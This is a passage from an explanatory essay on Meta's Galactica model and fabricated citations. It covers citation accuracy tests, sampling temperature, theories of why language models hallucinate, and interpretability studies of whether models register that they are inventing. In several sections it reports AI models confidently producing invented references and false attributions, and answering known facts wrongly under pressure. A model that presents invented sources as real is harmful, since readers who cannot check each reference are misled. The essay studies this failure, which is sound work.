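The third test comes closest to what LeCun had advertised, a paper with relevant references, and the best model missed almost two times in three. The test is strict. Several works can often support the same sentence, but it accepts only the one cited in the original paper, so some of the misses may have been good citations. The first test may be easier than it looks, because its 644 pairs come from the Papers with Code website, which also supplied 13,430 documents in the training corpus.

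The comparison with search also counts all misses equally. When a search engine misses, it returns an existing work that doesn't fit, and the user can see this from the abstract. Galactica's misses include works that don't exist. A system could therefore be more accurate than search and still be the worse choice for someone who can't check every reference. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether this was true of Galactica. They also leave out an advantage of search engines, which give users a list to choose from.

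The team worried more about a bias towards famous papers. For each of the 1,869 passages, it counted how often the predicted and correct works appear in the corpus, then compared the two distributions. Small models predicted popular papers too often. The bias shrank as the models grew but did not disappear, and the team concluded in its paper that the model "likely requires augmentation" before production use. Taylor told Lambert that this bias had been the main worry about the planned citation assistant for Overleaf, because the tool could have brought the most cited papers even more citations.

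He also said that when the model had no specific work to offer, it sometimes cited a general review of the subject, which he found "really weird". Lambert suggested that this behavior probably came from the training data, and human authors do the same. This is a much milder fault for the reader than a fabricated citation, because the review exists and may lead to the right source.

### The temperature of the demo

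Taylor blamed the demo's poor citations on its temperature setting. He told Lambert that the model cited well, but that for the demo the team "turned up the temperature to 0.7" to improve the generated text. The transcript has square brackets around the statement that this made the citations less accurate, and around the phrase in which he calls the trouble more a matter of implementation. The brackets suggest that someone inserted these words afterwards, so the most important part of the claim may be a later clarification. No other source confirms the setting.

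The effect itself is simple to calculate. Software applies a temperature *T* by raising each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability with which the software picks it. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the software more likely to pick the most likely token, and as the temperature approaches 0 it picks that token every time. A setting of 0.7 therefore favors the most likely token more than the model's own probabilities do. Taylor's "turned up" must mean raised from a lower setting, perhaps one that always picked the most likely token. Such a setting suits references but tends to make longer prose repetitive.

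In an invented example, the model is halfway through a title and three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.7, the software raises each probability to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This gives 0.727, 0.067 and 0.014, which rescale to about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 so that they add up to 1. If a title has eight tokens like this one, the software picks the most likely token all eight times with a probability of 0.90 to the eighth power, or about 43%. In more than half of all attempts, at least one token is not the most likely one, which would never happen if the software always took the top token.

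If Galactica departs from a real paper's title at the first word, it may go on to produce the title of another real paper. A departure near the end is more likely to produce a title that nobody has used.

The example also assumes that the model is equally unsure at every step, which would not be true for a famous paper. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each of the eight steps and one alternative has the rest, the software reproduces the whole title about 99% of the time at the same temperature. If the probabilities at each step are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it does so about once in a thousand attempts. Temperature introduces errors mostly where the model's probabilities are spread out, which is most likely for works that the corpus seldom mentions.

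Taylor's explanation therefore plausibly accounts for part of the problem. A lower setting would have helped the model reproduce titles it had learned fairly well. It could not have supplied titles the model had not learned, because choosing the most likely token at each step can still produce a citation to a paper that does not exist. The user would then get the same fabricated citation every time and might take the repetition for confirmation.

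The team could also have improved the references without making the prose worse. The model's output has markers at the start and end of each reference, so the software could have lowered the temperature at the first marker and raised it again at the second. Taylor does not say whether anyone considered this.

### What careful selection achieved

One argument for a curated corpus was that models trained on unfiltered text may repeat its misinformation. On TruthfulQA, however, the largest version of Galactica scored 26%, only a little better than the other models. *Galactica* reports 21% for OPT, Meta's general-purpose model with 175 billion parameters, and 19% for BLOOM, an open model of about the same size. The team called Galactica's performance low in absolute terms and concluded, because the corpus was curated, that data alone does not explain why language models struggle with this test.

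The five-point lead over OPT may not be due to the corpus, because the team also added task prompts to the training text and admits that it did not separate their effect from that of the scientific papers. TruthfulQA is also only indirect evidence about references, since many of its questions concern subjects such as law and finance. The model card on Hugging Face is more direct, stating that training on a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts". This matches the appendix tables, in which fabrication was most common for the papers with the fewest mentions.

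Other tests in the paper show where selection did help. The largest Galactica correctly wrote 68.2% of 434 well-known equations when given their names, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3 and 8.9% for OPT. It correctly named the constellation containing a given galaxy cluster 24.2% of the time, hardly better than OPT's 21.7%. A well-known equation appears in thousands of papers and textbooks, whereas the position of one galaxy cluster, like a reference to an obscure paper, may appear in only a handful.

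The team also tested Galactica on Known Unknowns, one of 57 general tasks, which checks whether a model can tell questions with known answers from questions nobody knows the answer to. The largest Galactica scored 41.3%, below the 50.0% of the version with 30 billion parameters and the 52.2% of OPT. Judging from these percentages, the test had about 46 questions, so the two Galactica models differed by only four answers. That difference is too small to show that the larger model was worse, but the result gives no sign of improvement with size, whereas citation accuracy rose steadily as the models grew.

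Training a model on clean text removes false statements it might copy, but can't prevent it from combining true ones in new ways. A fabricated citation is usually such a combination, with a real author, real terminology and a title in the usual style. Models assign these combinations a high probability for statistical reasons that apply to language models in general.

### Retrieval as the alternative to memory

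The team knew of an alternative, the retrieval-augmented model, in which software searches a collection of documents for material related to the request and passes what it finds to the language model before it writes its answer. A reference can then come from the record of a document that the search found. *Galactica* names three such systems, RAG, RETRO and Atlas, and describes them as ways to make up for the weaknesses of memory in the weights. The language model can also be smaller, because its weights have less to store, but it needs a search system and a database alongside it.

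Meta's team chose to test how far it could get with the model's weights alone, without retrieval. It noted a "strong case" for adding retrieval in later work and expected that larger models would still need it for fine-grained knowledge, such as the sequence of a particular protein. The team had advice on retrieval, since the acknowledgements thank Patrick Lewis and Sebastian Riedel, two of the researchers behind RAG.

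This was a reasonable research question, and the citation tests gave an interesting answer. But a reference is fine-grained knowledge, because its title has to be exactly right, while a summary can reword a theory and remain true. The paper nevertheless presents citation as evidence that language models could replace the storage and retrieval of documents. The authors even used Galactica to suggest missing citations for the paper itself. They were well placed to do so because they knew the literature and could recognise a made-up title.

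The paper lists a verification layer as future work but does not describe what form it might take. A basic version for references was feasible. The markers show exactly where each title starts and ends, and the team had already built an index of all the references for the keyword search in its tests. Software could have looked up every generated title in that index and withheld any that were missing. This would also have withheld some genuine references to works outside the index, and it would not have caught the false biographies and dates in the demo's articles.

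According to the appendix, 54.5% of references were fabricated for methods whose paper has one mention. Such a check would have removed them, assuming the index was complete. The remaining references would all have led to real papers, but fewer than one in three would have led to the right one.

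## Why training on text leads to false statements about rare facts

Galactica invented references most often for works that its training text seldom mentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect any model that predicts text well to make false statements about rare facts, even if its training text contains no errors. The theorem fits references less well than it first appears to, and a newer theory about limited memory may explain fabricated citations better.

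### The assumptions

Kalai and Vempala consider facts that follow no rule, such as that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Nobody can work out that this is true without having read it, whereas anyone who understands numbers can work out that 572 is less than 120,523. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that makes up whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones, because people ate only a small fraction of the lunches it could describe.

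The theorem describes an idealised world:

- The training text consists of documents drawn independently from a source that doesn't change.
- Each document states at most one fact of this kind, and all the stated facts are true.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- Nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.
- The model writes without a prompt.

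Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier. Real text contains errors, and a user can ask about something that doesn't exist, so Kalai and Vempala expect real models to do worse. They concede that some features of real text might help, such as the presence of several facts in one document.

They also need a definition of calibration that suits a model that writes statements instead of answering questions. Suppose a model generates each statement in some group with a probability of one in a million. The model is calibrated if those statements each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in the source. The definition covers whole statements because calibration on single words means little. Trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it, are calibrated word by word, but they mostly produce gibberish and so rarely state a believable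 falsehood.

### Estimating what the sample missed

No sample of text contains every fact in its source. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source will state a fact that the sample lacks. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample.

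Suppose someone samples 1,000 references from the literature, and 200 of them cite papers that appear only once in the sample. If you remove one reference at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 cites the same paper, because that is true only of those 200. The next reference sampled from the literature is in almost the same position as the one you removed, so the estimated probability that it cites an unseen paper is also 20%.

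The 1,000 is the number of references, not papers. If the other 800 references were all to the same 100 papers, the sample would contain 300 papers. Two thirds of the papers would be mentioned only once, but the estimate would still be 20%.

A calibrated model trained on this sample has to give about 20% of its probability to papers that aren't in the sample, because such papers make up about 20% of the references in the literature. But the sample contains no information about which unseen titles are real. There are far more plausible titles than papers, so nearly all of that 20% goes to titles that nobody has used, and about one in five references the model generates would be fabricated.

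The model could reproduce all 200 papers perfectly and still fabricate a fifth of its references, because the 200 papers are used only to estimate how many others the sample missed. The figure assumes that the model is calibrated, and it describes references that the model produces without a prompt, so it doesn't give the error rate for a user who asks about a famous paper.

### The lower bound

In its simplest form, the bound that Kalai and Vempala prove holds with a probability of at least 99%:

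hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*M* is the Good-Turing estimate, *F* the number of facts, *H* the number of possible falsehoods of the same type and *n* the number of documents. Miscalibration measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model's probabilities are from those of a calibrated model.

In the example, *M* is 0.20. If there are a million possible false references for every real one, the third term is only 0.0003. But with 1,000 references, the last term is about 0.22, which is larger than *M*, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a million references and the same share of single mentions, the last term falls to 0.007, and a perfectly calibrated model would have to fabricate at least 19% of its references.

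No general theorem could set the bound much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that stores every fact in its training text. With probability *M* it outputs a random statement not in that text, and otherwise a random stored fact. The program would be useless as a language model, but it is nearly calibrated and its hallucination rate is at most *M*.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, which the bound allows.

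*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats the simulation with a model that predicts each word from the one before it, and reports that the extra weight reduced hallucination only modestly and unevenly. Adding random noise, a technique for protecting private data, also worsened calibration but made hallucination more frequent. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theorem guarantees, but whether the actual rate falls depends on whether the model shifts probability towards facts.

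### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Vempala and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 that covered more kinds of error. They start from the premise that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that often fails to tell them apart must therefore also write some invalid statements.

To make this precise, they turn the language model into a judge. The judge takes a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The result is:

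err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |*V*| is the number of valid statements.
- *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all the statements the judge accepts with their total probability in the training source.

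The inequality comes from adding up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of all the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model generates. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training source. A calibrated model then gives 10% of its own probability to statements that the judge rejects. Valid statements can account for only a small part of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest goes to errors. The model therefore generates errors about 20% of the time, twice the judge's 10% error rate on the test, which is why the inequality has a factor of 2.

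For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, since every person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is also small in base models. If the accepted statements had too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest to fit would reduce the training penalty. Training is a search for such improvements and should find one this simple. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so.

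One reason the judge can fail is that some facts follow no pattern. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues extend the earlier bound to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This bound again includes a correction for the size of the training set, about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

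The model may also be too weak for the task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, so it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" using only "out of". Those two words don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so if half of the sentences are about a man and half about a woman, the model will be wrong at least half the time. The phrase isn't rare, and more examples of it wouldn't help.

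### Whether references fit the theory

Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, the three assistants gave three different titles. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". These models are post-trained, so their answers can't give an error rate for a base model, but the error looks much like the ones Galactica made.

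The text before a reference gives clues to its subject, so titles are not completely arbitrary. But the clues only suggest which words a title is likely to contain, not whether such a paper exists. In this respect, references fit the assumption of arbitrariness fairly well.

References may not be rare enough for Kalai and Vempala's theorem to explain fabricated citations, although people often use it that way. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors want people to know about their work, and that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on a CV, on a university's website and in several indexes. Few papers would then occur only once in a large collection of web text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. Kalai also calls the estimate small for references in *When calibration goes awry*, the abstract of a talk.

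The argument assumes a corpus drawn from the whole web, but Galactica's contained few web pages and, for most papers, only the abstract, without the reference list. A paper could easily occur just once, or not at all. To estimate the missing mass, one would need the share of all references in the corpus that go to works mentioned only once, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

Even a high figure would not explain the results in Meta's appendix, where the smaller model often fabricated a reference even though the right paper was in its training text, sometimes mentioned several times. A program that only copied titles from that text would never have fabricated one. The lower bound concerns facts missing from the training text, so it does not explain failures on facts the text contains.

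The 2023 theorem also counts any citation of a real paper as factual, even if the paper doesn't fit the context. It therefore covers citations of papers that don't exist, but not misplaced citations of real ones. The version with prompts covers both, because it requires an answer to fit the question.

The bound applies to Galactica despite its repeated passes over its corpus, because the bound holds for any way of training on a given set of documents. Further passes add no new papers, so the missing mass stays the same. Repetition can help a model memorise the papers it has seen, but too much can also spoil its calibration by making it assign too much probability to its training text.

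Real corpora do break another of the theorem's assumptions, that samples are independent. Papers by the same group tend to cite the same works, and Meta's team chose its sources deliberately. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore apply only roughly to the references that Galactica's users wanted.

Kalai and Vempala suspect that false references come from limited capacity instead. A model can have far more parameters than there are papers and still lack room for every reference, because the same parameters have to store everything else it has learned. The Galactica model in the citation test had 6.7 billion parameters for 48 million papers, or about 140 per paper, and those parameters also had to cover grammar, chemistry and code.

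Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a theory of this kind of failure. They treat memorising random facts as a membership test, where the task is to determine whether a plausible claim is among the facts learned. Bloom filters, long used by engineers for such tests, save memory by accepting a few items that don't belong to the set. Guo and Li prove that something similar holds for models when facts are rare among plausible claims. If memory is limited, the most efficient way to use it is to give some false claims high confidence rather than forget some facts or abstain. This is true even with perfect data and the best possible training, and they also found the effect in experiments on artificial and real data.

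This account fits the appendix results better than the missing mass does, because it predicts false titles even when the right paper is in the training text. It would also explain why the model's output showed no sign of doubt. But Guo and Li's theorem concerns facts without a pattern, and nobody appears to have tested it on Galactica.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim that no training method can eliminate hallucination from language models. They define hallucination broadly, as any failure to match a "ground truth" function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input.

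The proof uses an old technique called diagonalisation. It starts with a table that has a row for every model and a column for every question, with the model's answer in each cell. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once. In a variation of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

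The proof is valid, but it depends on defining the truth specifically so that the models get it wrong. The scientific literature did not come about in this way. An ordinary list can hold the titles of all existing papers, so the proof does not show that a model must get them wrong. Xu and colleagues' practical examples are mostly hard computing problems, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. For a length of 50 there are more than a quadrillion such strings, so no existing model could finish the list. Few people would call this failure a hallucination, and it has little in common with inventing a paper.

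Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that being wrong on infinitely many inputs need not matter. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many questions, but none that people will ask. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. They argue that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the method rather than a fundamental limit of computation.

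This answers Xu and colleagues, but it is less reassuring than the title suggests. The proof makes no assumptions about how the answers to different questions are related. "Enough" data must therefore include examples of nearly every question that users are likely to ask, and rare facts are where such examples run out. Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem because they take it to concern training data that differ from the real world. Kalai and Vempala draw their training data from the same source that they use to judge the model, and the data's only shortcoming is that the sample is finite.

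*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents another impossibility proof and reviews several more, including an argument that detecting hallucinations is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. These results apply equally to Einstein's birthday and to an obscure dissertation, so they can't explain why models get the first right and the second wrong. The statistical theories are meant to explain that difference.

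### Abstention and lookup

Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues go further, arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The inequality allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining if it gives up calibration to its training text. When a model answers "I don't know" to everything, and its training text almost never contains this reply, the judge accepts only "I don't know" and rejects nearly every valid statement in the test. The judge is therefore wrong about half the time, which makes the first term close to 1. But *δ* is also close to 1, because the model gives all its probability to a reply that hardly occurs in the training text. The two cancel out, so the minimum error rate that the inequality guarantees is zero.

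A base model has no reason to admit that it doesn't know a fact, because its training rewards it for matching the text, and published authors seldom interrupt a sentence to say that they have forgotten the source. Galactica's citation format made such an admission even less likely. In its training text, the opening citation marker always introduced a title, since an author with nothing to cite would not have put a reference there. Once a user had typed the marker, a well-trained model would give almost all its probability to titles, whether or not it had learned the right one. Kalai and Vempala expect even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

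Giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, hallucination is unavoidable because of "innovation", the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because in this framework everything in the training data is true. Conversely, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model innovates.

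This result depends on the assumption that unseen statements give no clue to their truth. That assumption is wrong for arithmetic and for much of science, so the result does not limit a model to repeating its training text when it explains an idea in new words or solves a new equation. The assumption is reasonable for the titles of papers, because a reference should always be to a work that already exists, and an invented title is never useful.

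Looking up references helps with both of the causes above. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database containing only facts from the training text can help, because it supplies facts the model failed to store. A database with additional records, such as a current library catalogue, also reduces the number of papers that the system has no information about. If the software then withholds every title it can't find, the system as a whole never cites a paper outside its records. It is therefore no longer calibrated to the literature, but this matters little to a reader.

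A system that can look up facts still needs to abstain sometimes. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search may find nothing useful, and the system then either guesses or abstains, depending on its later training.

The theory therefore supports a limit on what a base model such as Galactica can do from memory. It can't recall papers that were missing from its training text, it may not have the capacity to store all the papers that were included, and its training does little to prevent it from inventing a title when it can't recall one. These limits did not require Meta to put Galactica online without a catalogue to check its references.

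## Whether a model can tell that it is making something up

A model that can't recall a paper may still hold information that distinguishes an invented title from a real one. If so, ignorance only partly explains a fabricated citation, because a system that used this information could have withheld the title or marked it as doubtful. Researchers have looked for this information in models' answers to questions about their own output and in the numbers that models compute as they write. They studied models other than Galactica, many of them assistants.

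### Base models as judges of their own answers

In July 2022, four months before the Galactica demo, the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a large study of base models. The researchers first had a model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. They then gave the model a new prompt containing the question, its answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability it gave to "(A)". Their largest model had 52 billion parameters. Across trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, the answers it gave more than a 50% probability of being true were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

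The model needed help to do this well. Kadavath and colleagues first showed it 20 solved examples. Without examples, the probability it gave usually stayed close to 50%. More examples improved its calibration more than its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. On short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own attempts. It could then compare "James Monroe" with "Thomas Jefferson" before judging whether one of them was the third president.

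Nothing in a model's input marks which tokens it wrote, so this is a test of judging text that happens to be its own. Its own errors may be harder to judge than other people's because it produced them by picking plausible words. In line with this, smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to sort into right and wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, whether it was given five examples or 20. A base model can apparently judge a specific answer fairly well and still be poor at rejecting every answer on offer, which it needs to do when someone asks for a reference that doesn't exist.

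The team also trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would answer correctly. The model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers became the training target for an extra output added to the model. The table gives the largest model's results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

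| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictions also changed with the contents of the prompt. When the team asked which state had established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that its answer would be right. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame, the prediction rose to 78%.

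A model could score well here just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, much as Galactica was with its corpus, and the second on one pass plus text from the web. The first model's average prediction was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the second got right. The second model averaged 48% on questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the first did. Each model's predictions were higher on the questions it got right, but only slightly, so they probably reflect the difficulty of the question to a large extent. The training also adjusted the whole model, so these results show what a base model can learn to predict, which may be more than it registers without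 such training.

### Asking who wrote an invented paper

References suit this kind of research because it is easy to check whether a title exists. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested six post-trained models: GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model.
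2. They searched the web for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the search every time and the others 99 times.
3. They asked the same model, in three separate sessions, who had written each work.
4. They had the model compare the lists of authors in pairs and estimate the overlap from 0 to 100%. A low average marked the title as probably invented.

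For example, when asked directly, a model confirmed that a paper entitled "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and two different people, Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, in another. The sessions have to be separate because a model that sees its earlier answer may repeat it. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses one at a time and ask open questions.

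The method works because a model that has learned a paper's authors gives most of its probability to one list. If it gives the right list a 90% probability, three answers will all be right about 73% of the time. If it has only the title and spreads its probability evenly over ten plausible lists, three answers will agree 1% of the time.

GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%, while the Llama models invented between 66.2% and 76.7%. For GPT-4, the questions about authors separated real from invented titles with an AUC of 0.878. Asking ten times whether the title existed did about as well, with an AUC of 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the questions about authors worked better than the direct ones. Combining both kinds gave the best results for every model, but neither kind worked well for the smaller Llama models.

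An AUC of 0.878 means that if you pick one real and one invented title at random, the method ranks them in the wrong order about one time in eight. Some errors arise because an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many of the invented titles combined real ones in this way, and a familiar subject can suggest the same author every time. The method also rejects some real papers because the model has learned their titles but not their authors.

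Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the problem lies partly in how systems generate text, since the models already held enough information to catch many of their inventions. This is the closest that behavioural research comes to showing that a model could have done better on references. However, the information became available only after the model had written the title and answered several more questions. Whether the model knew at the time that it was inventing the title depends partly on how one defines knowing. This matters less to a developer, who can use software to put the questions to the model before a user sees the title. The team considered the method too expensive for regular use and conceded that looking titles up in an index would be more accurate.

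### Familiar and unfamiliar names inside a model

A model may also compute information that its answers don't reflect. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such information in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). For every token, a model like Gemma keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates. The team used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite this list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

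The team prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. One feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Like a typical fabricated citation, each of the last two titles is a real one with a word changed.

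To find out whether these features affect behaviour, the team changed them while the model was running. It replaced the list of numbers *x* at the entity's last token, and at the tokens that close the question, with

*x*_new = *x* + *αd*

where *d* is the direction of the feature and *α* the strength of the change. In 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, decline almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often than usual. Asked about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, the unmodified model declined to answer, but with the "known" feature strengthened it made up details about him.

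The change was about twice as large as the list of numbers itself, so these results show what the features can do at that strength, which may differ from what they do normally. In a second experiment, which is more informative about their normal role, the team altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write the "unknown" feature, and refusals became much rarer. The features had similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

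These results are relevant to Galactica because the team found the features in the base version of Gemma, using autoencoders trained on that version. The same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, and Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training put an existing mechanism to a new use. Learning to predict text can therefore be enough to produce a signal for unfamiliar names. But Gemma 2 is a later model with different training data, so this doesn't establish that Galactica had the same signal.

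The "unknown" feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, move information about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. When the feature is strong, these heads draw less on the name, so the model presumably has to rely more on what usually follows such a question.

The signal only weakly affects what the model says about its own knowledge. The team asked Gemma 2 2B to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and changing the features moved its answers only a little. So a user who asked Gemma directly would get less information than the model contains.

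Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error in questions that the chat models did answer. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, one feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.732. That is well above chance, but a filter based on the feature would miss many errors. In ordinary text, the feature was active on sentences about things nobody had disclosed, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

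A model can also be familiar with a name and still have wrong information about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the research to other languages, describes the model confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the entity features still affected its answer. The features seem to control whether the model uses the information it has stored about a name, even if that information is wrong.

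### A refusal that familiar names switch off

The same post compares these features with a mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In that assistant, refusal is the default, and features for known entities suppress it. Anthropic's researchers traced which features contributed to particular answers and then strengthened or weakened those features.

When Haiku gets a question in a conversation format, features associated with being unable to answer activate whatever the subject. If someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses these features, and Haiku replies that it has no record of him. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar person suppress them, and Haiku answers basketball. When the researchers strengthened the familiarity features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport, seemingly at random. When they weakened the familiarity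 features for Jordan, some of Haiku's answers became noncommittal.

Haiku's refusal depends on the format. When the researchers removed the conversation format and had it complete a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "pickleball". Galactica always worked roughly this way, because it had learned to continue documents and had no default refusal that a familiar name could switch off.

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write, and showed no sign of doubt. This is a false attribution rather than a fabricated citation, since the paper is real. Haiku declined to answer when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

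Some of the familiarity features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the refusal features recovered and Haiku eventually declined to answer. When they strengthened the familiarity features for Batson, Haiku made something up. The best explanation is that recognising Karpathy's name switched off Haiku's refusal, even though Haiku could not recall any of his papers.

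The signal measured familiarity with the author, while the question required knowledge of his publications, so it would be misleading to say that the model knew its answer was false and gave it anyway. Still, the weaker activation for Karpathy suggests that Haiku had some indication of this difference and made too little use of it. Fabricated citations often carry the names of real specialists, as Galactica's did, so a check on names alone would miss many of them.

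Anthropic's account of the mechanism is incomplete. The changes needed to alter an answer were much larger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline to answer questions about Jordan.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these errors from ignorance in three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They had each model answer trivia questions six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and left out everything in between.

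They then asked the models about the known facts again in different settings. The mildest added an instruction to be factual and precise. Another introduced two students, Alice and Bob, with some spelling mistakes and a hint that Bob only needed to pass his test. The harshest put three other questions with false answers before the real question. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the models got 4% to 12% of the known facts wrong in the mildest setting and 11% to 24% in the harshest. Mistral, for example, first placed the Java Trench correctly in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual answers.

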